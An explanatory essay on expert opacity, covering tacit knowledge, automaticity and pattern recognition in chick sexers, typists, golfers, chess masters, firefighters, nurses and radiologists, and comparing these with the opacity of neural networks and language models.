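# Expert opacity: why experts cannot fully explain their decisions, and how this compares with opacity in AI

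## What expert opacity means

Expert opacity is a skilled person's inability to explain fully and correctly what a decision was based on. People have reported it in doctors, chess players, wine tasters and many others who rely on a trained eye or hand. The subject has drawn new attention because many artificial intelligence (AI) systems also give good answers without anyone, including the people who built them, being able to fully explain how. How similar the two problems are depends on what the explanation leaves out and who lacks that information.

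Professional chick sexers are a well-known example of experts who often have no idea how they decide. Egg producers want to pick out the female chicks within hours of hatching, since males eat feed but don't lay eggs. Most people can't tell the two sexes apart. A sexer opens each chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) puts the speed at 1,000 chicks an hour and the accuracy at over 98%. A sexer quoted in *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

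The sexer has tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person cannot fully put into words. An expert may still be able to convey part of it. Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson could circle the place to look on a set of pictures, and the two psychologists used these to work out the rule that the bump bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the contrast, he agreed with it.

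They then gave a one-page version of the rule, which took about a minute to read, to people who had never sexed a chick. The test was a set of 18 pictures of mostly rare and difficult birds. The novices' accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while a comparison group without the instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures. After reading the instructions, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the professionals had been relying on something close to the rule all along.

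The instruction page does not cover the whole skill. Chick sexers do much better with live birds than with pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that this is partly because a sexer can vary the pressure of the thumbs and watch the bump change shape, which the page does not mention. Non-experts also have trouble explaining their judgments. As Horsey points out, hardly anyone can say on what basis they classify something as a chair or a tiger. Experts differ in that they have worked for years to acquire this kind of ability and other people depend on the results.

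### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." A favourite example was the bicycle. A rider who starts to tip must steer into the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. Most riders have never heard of this formula. Polanyi observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that a rider may have an entirely wrong idea of how they stay up and still cycle happily, and that learning the formula by heart would not help a beginner.

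Polanyi based his explanation on attention. People attend to one thing, such as a face, by relying on many others that they do not attend to, such as its features. He called awareness of the first focal and awareness of the others subsidiary. The subsidiary clues help only while attention is elsewhere, so a pianist who concentrates on the fingers may seize up. Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked.

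Researchers may still be able to identify the clues that an expert cannot describe. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but replied that the skilled person knew how to make those movements before anyone had identified them. His position therefore allows for the kind of work that Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson. Polanyi also made the stronger claim that no knowledge could be wholly explicit, because using any statement takes an understanding that the statement does not contain. One can doubt this stronger claim and still accept that experts are often opaque.

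In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim of the game. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Giving him another fact, about how to apply the maxims, does not solve the problem, because he must also apply that fact intelligently, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing that certain things are true. Psychologists draw a related distinction between declarative knowledge, which is knowledge of facts that a person can state, and procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something and which a person shows by doing it.

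Ryle and Polanyi made different points about skill. Ryle's clever player might talk at length about the game. Ryle held that one can always explain in principle, if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that hearing the explanation does not give the listener the skill. Expert opacity is the condition of Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride but cannot explain how.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

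Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks the single label "tacit knowledge" has hidden three different things. Collins's first published paper, in 1974, described how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser. Builders needed personal contact with someone who already had one working. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins looks back and judges that much of what passed between them was tacit for no deep reason, since people keep secrets or fail to realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and anyone who took the trouble could put it into words, at least a piece at a time.

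Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe how to do it, but scientists could in principle, and Polanyi's formula for balancing is a start. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one member. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the rules for language as an example. Another is a master baker's sense of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still pass, which depends on what other people will accept. Collins currently sees no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, but allows that someone may find one.

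Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, and chick sexing is an example. None of the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed recalled seeing a simple diagram of the two shapes during training. Someone could have drawn the contrast decades earlier, so this part of the skill looks relational. The way sexers move their thumbs looks somatic. It therefore helps to ask which kind is involved when an expert "just knows", because some kinds are much easier to explain than others.

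### Is knowing how a form of knowing that?

Stanley and Williamson (2001) reject Ryle's distinction, arguing in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, to know how to swim is to know of some way of swimming that it is a way for oneself to swim. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates a difficulty with this view. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows the relevant fact but would still fail a swimming test. Defenders of the view reply that one must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, knowing it in the way that someone who can act on it does. Critics find the phrase obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

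The defenders have a better answer to Ryle's regress. People act on facts all the time without first contemplating them. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the doorknob without thinking about doorknobs. If so, using factual knowledge does not have to begin with a further act of intelligent thinking, and the regress never starts.

Evidence from brain injury has not settled whether skill depends on knowing facts. After an operation to relieve epilepsy, the patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts, yet got better over ten trials at tracing a star seen only in a mirror. HM seems to have gained a skill without learning facts. But HM could not begin any session until someone had explained the task again, so facts seem to have played some part.

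Little would follow for expert opacity if Stanley and Williamson were right that skill is a kind of factual knowledge. The sexer would know a fact about chicks and still be unable to put it into words. Stanley's own example is a punch-drunk boxer who can show how he fights a left-hander and say "This is the way", but can say no more. Knowing how to do a task is different from knowing how to explain it, as several defenders of the view insist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes ball players who believe that they track a falling ball the whole way, when their eyes actually jump ahead of it one or more times as they move to catch it. Their description of their skill is wrong whether or not the skill is a kind of factual knowledge.

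### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. This definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies it to AI. Zednik takes these elements to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. Opacity in this sense depends on the person as well as the system. Similarly, a textbook figure showing the difference between male and female chicks was obscure to Irving Biederman, who had tried now and then for nearly twenty years to see the difference, but Carlson saw it at once.

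The word "relevant" limits "all", which taken strictly would make nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone. What is relevant depends on what a person needs. Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. A teller needs to know what to type into each field. An engineer who wants to improve the program needs to know what happens between input and output. A customer whom the bank turns down presumably wants to know which facts counted against them. An explanation could fully answer one of these people without telling the other two what they need to know.

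People tend to use the term "black box" for several different situations. An expert may be opaque to a layperson who lacks the training. A cardiologist's reasons can be clear to another cardiologist but mean nothing to the patient, who could understand them after enough study. Patients rely on such doctors every day, and some writers take this as a model for relying on AI. Chick sexers are opaque even to themselves, because they cannot fully explain how they tell male chicks from female ones. More practice would not give them the explanation, and colleagues with the same training may lack it too. It took an outsider's study to recover part of it.

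An AI model is opaque to its developers in yet another way, because of how it is built. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function to the units that follow. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure runs through a great many examples and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors.

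A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. It writes by making a prediction, adding the result to the text, and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody writes the rules of English into it. So a machine can now use language fluently although the rules remain as unwritten as they were when Collins took them as an example of collective tacit knowledge. (Collins would resist saying that the machine has the knowledge, on the ground that machines do not share human social life.)

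Developers choose the network's design, training procedure and examples, and they can normally read every weight afterwards. But as Zednik notes, they are often the first to ask for an explanation. The weights interact in complicated ways, and what a network has learned does not correspond neatly to individual weights. Developers have a complete list of the model's connection strengths, which nobody has for the brain of a sexer like Carlson, but the list does not explain the model's decisions. Companies may also keep a model's workings secret from outsiders, but that is opacity of Collins's relational kind, which disclosure would remove.

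### Causes, justifications and faithful explanations

Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may want the cause of the decision or a justification for it. The cause is whatever in fact produced the decision. A justification is a reason that would support the decision, whether or not it helped produce it. Suppose a doctor looks at a patient, feels that something is wrong, and orders a scan. Writing up the case later, the doctor mentions a raised pulse. A raised pulse may be an excellent reason for a scan, but it may have played no part in this decision if the doctor was reacting to the colour of the patient's skin. The note is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the decision, and a reader could easily take it for a report of the cause when it is only a justification.

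An expert's decisions can also be reliable when the expert cannot explain them. Hatcheries kept careful records because they paid chick sexers by the number of birds correctly sexed. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A long record of correct decisions is a good reason to trust a sexer's next one, but it doesn't show what the sexer saw. Horsey reports that chick sexing interests philosophers because it seems to be knowledge that the knower cannot rationally justify. Bird-watchers, who learn to recognise a species by its overall look, or "jizz", regard such identifications as reliable but generally still want some objective check.

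An explanation of what caused a decision is plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. Skilled readers, for instance, mostly have the impression that they recognise whole words at a glance, which is a plausible explanation of how they read. But in experiments that Horsey describes, people who were asked a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then shown the word "rows" often said yes, apparently because it sounds like "rose". This mistake makes sense if readers turn letters into sounds on the way to the meaning without noticing, and is hard to explain if they go by the look of the word alone.

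The sexers' own accounts deserve the same suspicion. They said that, besides looking at the bump, they matched each bird to one of many "types". One sexer put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. These accounts probably left out what mattered most, because a single contrast between two shapes was enough to make novices err much as the professionals did. Matching by type is still plausible, and sexers may do it for the rarest birds.

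A listener can immediately judge whether an explanation is plausible, but judging whether it is faithful takes evidence about how the decision was made, such as a decoy word or a comparison of errors. The person giving the explanation may have no more of that evidence than the listener. The need for such evidence is even clearer with language models, because they learn from text in which people constantly give reasons for what they do. We should therefore expect a model to give a fluent and sensible account of its answer whether or not the account is faithful.

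## How practice turns deliberate steps into automatic ones

Beginners can often say what they are doing because they work one step at a time and keep reminding themselves what comes next. In 1964, the psychologist Paul Fitts described three stages through which practice changes this. Learners first talk themselves through the task, then gradually stop doing so as they correct their mistakes, and then keep getting faster, sometimes indefinitely. Psychologists call the result automaticity, which means that a person does the task quickly, with little attention, and can report few of the steps.

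Fitts described the stages but did not explain what causes them. Two explanations from the 1980s have different consequences for expert opacity. John Anderson proposed that practice merges the steps into larger ones. Gordon Logan proposed that practice gives people a stock of remembered answers, so they no longer need the steps.

### Merging the steps

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, followed a school student through a set of geometry exercises. The student had just read that two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed this rule, he reread it, lost track of what he had worked out, and looked for the sides and the angle one at a time. After four more problems, he saw almost at once that the rule applied. He also no longer recited it, which Anderson took as evidence that he had stopped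 bringing it into working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at any moment.

In Anderson's theory, a beginner knows only facts about a skill and applies them using general rules for following instructions, much as a cook follows an unfamiliar recipe. This is slow because the beginner must keep recalling the facts and holding them in mind, but Anderson thinks it is also safe. A gullible child who hears that wanting something makes it happen can soon find out that this is false and ignore it. If the child had learned the idea directly as a rule for action, the child would never try to get anything.

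Practice then builds rules that are specific to the task. Each has a condition and an action. Anderson's example is dialling a telephone number, which a person might begin to do with two general rules:

- Rule 1: if you want to dial a number and A is its first digit, dial A.
- Rule 2: if you want to dial a number, you have just dialled A, and B comes after A, dial B.

If the second rule keeps following the first, the two merge:

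- Merged rule: if you want to dial a number, A is its first digit and B comes after A, dial A and then B.

Rule 2 could apply only once the person had registered that they had dialled A. The merged rule has no such condition, so this intermediate result never needs to enter working memory. The person still has to recall the digits, until a further process builds the digits of an often-used number into the rule. If Mary's number is 432-2815, the rule becomes "to ring Mary, dial 4 and then 3", and more merging extends it to all seven digits. The final rule is much faster than the original pair, but it works only for ringing Mary. Anderson calls the whole process knowledge compilation, after the way a computer translates a program into a form that runs directly.

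Someone thinking aloud can mention only what passes through working memory, so a person with the final rule has nothing to report between wanting to ring Mary and having dialled the number. They may still know the number as a fact, because compiling a fact does not erase it. People have occasionally found that they can dial a number but no longer say it, and Anderson suspects that they forgot a fact they had stopped using. An expert may likewise be able to recite what they learned as a student, but those facts no longer guide their actions. Practice also keeps adjusting the rules after they have formed, so the rules may no longer match the facts.

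Compiled rules work mainly in the direction people have practised them in. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite a comparison of people learning the programming language LISP. Some practised working out what code would produce, and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the task it had practised, although a later study found some transfer between the two. Experts mostly practise going from a case to a decision, and they may have had little practice at the different task of working back from a decision to the reasons for it.

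### Remembering the answer

Children first add small numbers by counting, but after enough practice they know that 8 and 5 make 13 without counting. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, treats this change as the model for automaticity in general. Logan assumes that paying attention to something both stores a memory of it and retrieves whatever the person has already stored about it. Each encounter leaves a separate trace. When a familiar problem recurs, all its traces race against each other and against the step-by-step method, and the person answers with whichever finishes first.

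Suppose that calculating an answer always takes 600 milliseconds (ms) and that retrieving a single trace takes 1,000 ms on average. The simplest assumption is that retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that one trace takes longer than t ms is exp(−t/1,000). Calculation finishes first only if every trace takes longer than 600 ms. With N independent traces, the chance of that is exp(−0.6N), so retrieval finishes first with probability 1 − exp(−0.6N).

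| Stored traces | Chance that retrieval wins | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 ms |
| 1 | 45% | 451 ms |
| 2 | 70% | 349 ms |
| 5 | 95% | 190 ms |
| 10 | over 99% | 100 ms |

Retrieving a single trace is slower than calculation on average, but it is sometimes quick, so it still finishes first almost half the time. Five traces nearly always include a quick one. The first few encounters save the most time, just as practice usually brings large gains early on and smaller ones later. The person in this example gets faster because they have accumulated more traces, not because calculation or retrieval has improved.

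Logan works through the exponential case because the mathematics is easy, but that case doesn't fit the data well. It implies that doubling the number of traces, N, halves the retrieval time, and people usually improve more slowly. Logan's own model therefore uses the more general Weibull distribution, which has an extra number, c, that sets its shape. The average time of the fastest trace is then proportional to N to the power −1/c, and the exponential is the special case where c is 1. If c is 2 and a single trace still averages 1,000 ms, retrieval takes over more slowly than in the exponential case, winning 25% of races with one trace and 76% with five.

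The race between calculation and memory is open to doubt. In experiments published in 1997, Rickard had people practise invented arithmetic problems and found that they had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they met each problem. That supports the general idea that people move from calculation to retrieval. But the speed-up followed the curve Logan predicts only within each method, not overall. Rickard concluded that people use one method or the other on each occasion, because attention does not allow them to run both at once.

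Whether or not retrieval races against calculation, it leaves a person little to report. A person may be able to notice each stage of a calculation, but retrieval, as Logan describes it, is a single step and may be over too quickly for anyone to observe how it works. The old method also remains available. An adult who is asked how they know that 8 and 5 make 13 can count it out, which justifies the answer very well even though counting didn't produce it.

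A faithful explanation would therefore take a different form under each theory. If Anderson is right about a particular skill, the original steps still shape the decision, and someone could in principle recover them from the merged rule. A complete explanation would be a list of past cases if Logan is right, because there would be no hidden steps to recover. Logan thinks people can probably learn in more than one way, and that each theory suits some tasks better than others.

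### What typists know about the keyboard

In Anderson's and Logan's accounts, the learner starts by following a method they could state. Typing suggests that people can learn a skill without ever being able to state some of the knowledge it uses. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), including Logan, asked typists to recall where the keys are and to recognise correct positions, and found their knowledge incomplete and often wrong. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* gives the results for 100 people, who averaged 72 words a minute, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy on a short typing test. The researchers then gave them a drawing of a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to fill in the letters. On average, they placed about 15 of the 26 correctly.

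To test whether the typists had known the layout as beginners and later forgotten it, the team had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Once reasonably proficient, they tried to fill in a blank keyboard and placed about 17 letters correctly, hardly more than the first group had managed on a layout they had used for years. The researchers concluded that typists do not memorise the positions even while they are learning. Logan suggested that people now pick up typing by trial and error when they are young, whereas his own typing class had begun by memorising the keyboard.

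This conclusion may be a little too strong. The Dvorak learners took the test only after they had become fairly proficient, so they could have learned some positions early on and forgotten them before the test. They could also place well over half the letters. Still, someone could plausibly learn to type without memorising the layout, because the letters are printed on the keys and a beginner can look for each one until they can type without looking.

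Typists can sometimes recover their knowledge of where the keys are by typing. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked typists to judge the direction from one key to another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than both those who could look at it and those who typed the two letters before answering. Typing the letters probably let people observe where their fingers went, much as someone might recover a phone number by dialling it and watching.

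An expert may be unable to explain a decision for either of two reasons. The expert may once have been able to state the basis for it but lost that ability through practice or disuse. This may be why surgeons who describe an operation leave out steps they perform. Or the expert may have picked up the knowledge without ever stating it, as many typists seem to have done. If the expert could once state the knowledge, an old textbook or the expert's own teacher may still have it. If the expert never stated it, there may be no written record, and an investigator has to work it out from what the expert does, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with chick sexing.

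### Golfers who forget their putts

Automaticity may also affect what people remember of an action they have just finished. As Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson recount in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Beilock and Carr (2001) asked novice and expert golfers to write a description of their last putt for a friend who had just walked in and wanted to make the same putt. Novices mentioned about two more steps than experts did about the mechanics of the stroke, such as the position of the hands. Beilock and Carr took this as evidence that experts putt without attending to each step, and so have little to remember.

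A follow-up study, *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution* (2002), supports this reading. Experienced golfers again remembered little of particular putts made with an ordinary putter, but they remembered a good deal when they had to use an oddly shaped one. Presumably, the odd shape forced them to pay attention to movements they could normally make without thinking.

Logan offers another explanation of why people remember so little of what they do automatically. In instance theory, every putt leaves a memory trace, but an expert has thousands of similar traces, and the more there are, the harder it is to pick out the latest. The same traces help when the golfer only needs to know how to putt, because any of them will do. The odd putter fits this explanation too, because a putt made with it would stand out.

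Arsal and colleagues doubt that the golfers' written descriptions show what they were thinking. Beilock and Carr had asked the golfers for instructions to a friend, not a report of their thoughts, and the golfers may have forgotten some of those thoughts before they began to write. Arsal and colleagues instead had 52 golfers think aloud while they putted. The more skilled half voiced more thoughts than the less skilled half, and both voiced more on harder putts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke. Arsal and colleagues argue that people let everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces become automatic because they are content to do them adequately, while experts keep more of their performance under deliberate control because they want to keep improving.

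The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if skilled golfers think less about moving the club and more about the putt they want to make. Similarly, a driver brakes without much thought but has to think about what the traffic ahead will do. If so, an expert could say a lot about a decision and still leave out the parts that have become automatic.

### When describing a skill makes it worse

Asking experts to explain themselves may change what they do next. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (not the Anderson who studied geometry students) taught 80 golfers a new putting task. Some then spent several minutes describing in detail what they had done, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* reports that among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts to return to their earlier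 standard as those who had done the verbal task. Describing their putting did not harm the less skilled golfers' performance.

Flegal and Michael Anderson attribute the loss to verbal overshadowing, in which putting a hard-to-describe memory into words interferes with using it later. Psychologists had already reported the effect for faces and the taste of wine. If they are right, the golfers' descriptions did not capture what they had learned and made it harder to use.

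The result does not show that explaining a skill always damages it. The better golfers in the study were intermediate players, not professionals, and University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?* notes that professionals who have practised talking about their technique may be less vulnerable. The study also did not measure long-term effects. Attention to technique is not necessarily harmful either. In another experiment that Arsal and colleagues describe, expert golfers consciously corrected a flaw they had chosen themselves and putted as well as before. In the studies where attention made skilled golfers worse, the experimenters had chosen what the golfers should attend to.

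### From movement to judgement

Both explanations of automaticity apply to judgement as well as movement. Anderson developed his with geometry proofs, and Logan tested his with arithmetic and with telling words from non-words. Mental steps, like movements, can evidently drop out of awareness. However, Logan's theory in its original form covers only problems that recur exactly, because it treats two cases as either identical or entirely different. Logan accepts that it would need further assumptions to deal with cases that are merely similar. A doctor never sees exactly the same patient twice, so expert judgement must depend on some way of recognising resemblance, such as the familiar groupings of pieces, or chunks, that chess players learn to see.

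Automaticity also requires a consistent task, where the same situation requires the same response each time. Typing is consistent because the letters stay in the same place. Many tasks that require professional judgement are only partly consistent, so we should expect people to do some of the work automatically and some deliberately.

There is a little direct evidence on whether experts forget their judgements as they seem to forget their putts. For a master's thesis, *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) asked chess players to choose a move and then describe how they had chosen it. Barr counted how many of four phases of thought each description mentioned, from sizing up the position to checking the final choice. When time was very short, strong players recalled an average of 1.0 phases and weaker players 1.6. Yet when Barr asked how such a move is made in general, the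 strong players mentioned more than three phases. With over three minutes more to think, strong players no longer recalled fewer phases than weaker players, averaging 1.8 against 1.6.

Each of these groups had only five players, so the averages could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, strong players forget their reasoning mainly when they have to decide quickly. They may even have skipped most of the phases and so had little to forget. In that case, their fuller general descriptions would be a poor guide to how they chose that particular move.

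The finding that attention can harm skilled performance seems to apply less well to mental skills. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) found that pressure made people worse at arithmetic only on hard problems they had practised little, apparently because worry distracted them. In putting, pressure seems to do harm by making skilled people attend to movements they normally make without thinking. The golf studies are therefore weak grounds for assuming that having to explain a diagnosis will make a doctor worse at diagnosis. The risk may be greater where the judgement rests on something hard to put into words, such as the look of a patient's face. A doctor might explain well which illnesses they considered but still be unable to say what made the patient look ill.

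## How experts decide by recognising patterns

A chess master often spots a good move almost at once, even in a position they have never seen before. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters thought of better moves to begin with, although they considered no more moves than weaker players and looked no further ahead. Weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves.

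De Groot did find a large difference in memory. Chess masters who saw a position for five seconds could rebuild it almost perfectly, and weaker players could not. This difference gave a clue to how good moves come to mind.

### Chunks on a chessboard

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated de Groot's test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each spent five seconds looking at a position from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up on an empty board. The master correctly placed about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the same pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

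The master evidently did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to chunking, which means storing a familiar group of things in memory as a single unit. People can hold only a few units in mind at once, but a unit can be large, so a short sentence is easier to remember than the same letters jumbled. A master sees familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees separate pieces, but random boards contain few such groups, so chunking helps little there.

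To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon timed the players. When players copied a position that stayed in view, the pieces they placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the start of a new chunk. In the memory test, pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as expected by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, the usual formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

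The results did not fit the theory perfectly. The master's first chunk was larger, as Chase and Simon had expected, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, nearly eight against five or six, although the theory predicted about the same number for all three players. Chase and Simon suggest that the master grouped some chunks into larger structures, or filled gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. A single master is also weak evidence. Later experiments have confirmed that strong players have a large advantage on real positions, but have also found a small advantage on random ones.

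These experiments measured only memory, but Chase and Simon inferred that the patterns a master recognises also bring moves to mind. For example, a queen and rook aimed at a castled king form a familiar attack with well-known continuations. A player who recognises the pattern can recall which moves usually work without calculating them. This resembles one of Anderson's merged rules, with the pattern as the condition and the move as the action. Recognising patterns also supplies what Logan's theory lacked, because two positions can share a pattern without being identical.

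Chase and Simon therefore think a master is right to speak of "seeing" a move. Reasoning that was once slow and conscious has become fast, unconscious perception, and they doubt that any player can describe it accurately. Simon later defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) adopt this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and cite Chase and Simon's estimate that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, far more than anyone could list. A master can usually analyse a move afterwards and show why it is good, but may not have found it through that analysis.

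### How fire commanders choose

A fire commander has much less time to analyse than most chess players. Gary Klein wanted to know how commanders choose between options under this time pressure, and he expected them to compare at least two. One fire chief began an interview by saying "I don't make decisions", according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

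For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for, without considering an alternative. Officers consciously compared options at only 18. Eight of those came from a single oil pumping station fire, which lasted almost a week and was outside the local firefighters' experience.

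Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model, in which the commander does not need to compare options. The commander first recognises the situation as typical of a kind they know, such as a fire at the back of a house. Recognising it gives them a goal, signs to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a usual course of action. If the situation fits well, the commander acts immediately. If something seems doubtful, they imagine carrying out the action and look for problems. They may then go ahead, adjust the plan, or drop it and turn to the next most usual action.

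In the study's most famous case, a captain led a crew into a burning house, found flames in a back room and sprayed them with water. The water had little effect. The room was becoming very hot, but it was strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on but suddenly ordered everyone out. The floor soon collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the captain had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as expected in an ordinary house fire.

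A fuller account of the same fire, in an appendix to the study, makes the captain seem less opaque. It quotes the captain saying that the fire "didn't react normally" and that "The quietness got me." So the captain could name the signs that had caused alarm, even without having known at the time that they pointed to a fire in the basement. However, the interview took place about ten years later, when the captain knew about the basement and might have worked out which signs should have mattered.

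A rescue from a motorway sign shows the imagined trial run more clearly. Two firefighters were holding on to a semi-conscious woman who lay face down across the metal bars that held the sign. The lieutenant in charge considered four ideas in less than a minute. The first was the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but the lieutenant pictured the crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. The second was another kind of strap, which had the same drawback. The third was to use that strap in a different way, but every method was too complicated to explain to the crew. The fourth was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which fastens easily from behind.

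The ladder belt was a poor choice because it was meant for firefighters in thick coats. The woman slid through it, and luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that tying a rope around her wrists would have worked. A commander who takes the first acceptable option can act quickly, but may never think of a better one.

The model rests mainly on officers' reports of their own thinking, and expert opacity calls such reports into question. Klein and colleagues accept that introspection does not give direct access to mental processes. To avoid leading the officers towards their own theory, they asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons. But they often had to infer how an officer had decided, and they did not formally check whether different researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. Officers might also have forgotten briefly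 weighing two options. The study is therefore better evidence that officers rarely remember comparing options than that they rarely compare them.

Some of the signs officers relied on were easy to name but hard to teach. One officer sent a crew off a factory roof because it felt spongy, and the fire turned out to be burning beneath it. But all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. Klein and colleagues say people can learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs.

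### Nurses who notice infections early

Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes recognise a dangerous infection in a very sick or premature newborn before a blood test detects it. Kahneman and Klein recount that the nurses in a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter could not at first describe how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular cases in detail, they uncovered a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

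A textbook on adult patients would therefore have been a poor guide to what the nurses were doing, and a nurse who repeated it would have given a plausible but false explanation. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the signs, and the researchers used them to train newcomers. With help, the nurses could evidently put at least part of their knowledge into words.

Particular cases are less useful for judging how often such hunches are right, because people probably remember a baby who turned out to be ill more readily than one who was fine. Measuring accuracy requires testing experts on cases whose answers are already known.

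### Cancer at a glance

Some radiologists have told researchers that when a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, comes up on the screen, they sometimes "just know it's bad". Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this claim in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed radiologists each image for half a second and asked whether the woman should come back for further examination. Half of the images had signs of cancer, one of the researchers told WBUR (2016), so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The radiologists, who had about 20 years' experience on average, were right around 75% of the time, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016).

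Evans and colleagues also express the result as a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of about 1. This statistic measures how well someone can tell two kinds of image apart, regardless of how inclined they are to say yes or no. A d′ of 0 means they cannot tell them apart. A d′ of 1 means that abnormal images look, on average, one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more suspicious than normal ones. At that level, a viewer who favours neither answer would be right about 69% of the time if both kinds were equally common, slightly below the figure in the hospital bulletin. The researcher stressed to WBUR that a glimpse is no substitute for a proper examination.

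When the researchers asked where the abnormality was, the radiologists did no better than chance. They could also often identify a cancer case from an image of the woman's other breast, which had no visible tumour. Evans and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were responding to something about the image as a whole. If a radiologist has a hunch, then examines the image properly and finds a lump, the lump is an excellent reason to recall the woman, but it may not have contributed to the hunch.

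This first impression seems to take training. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found that radiologists did better than untrained people, although the signal was weak. Radiologists did not consistently improve on their first impressions when they could look for as long as they liked.

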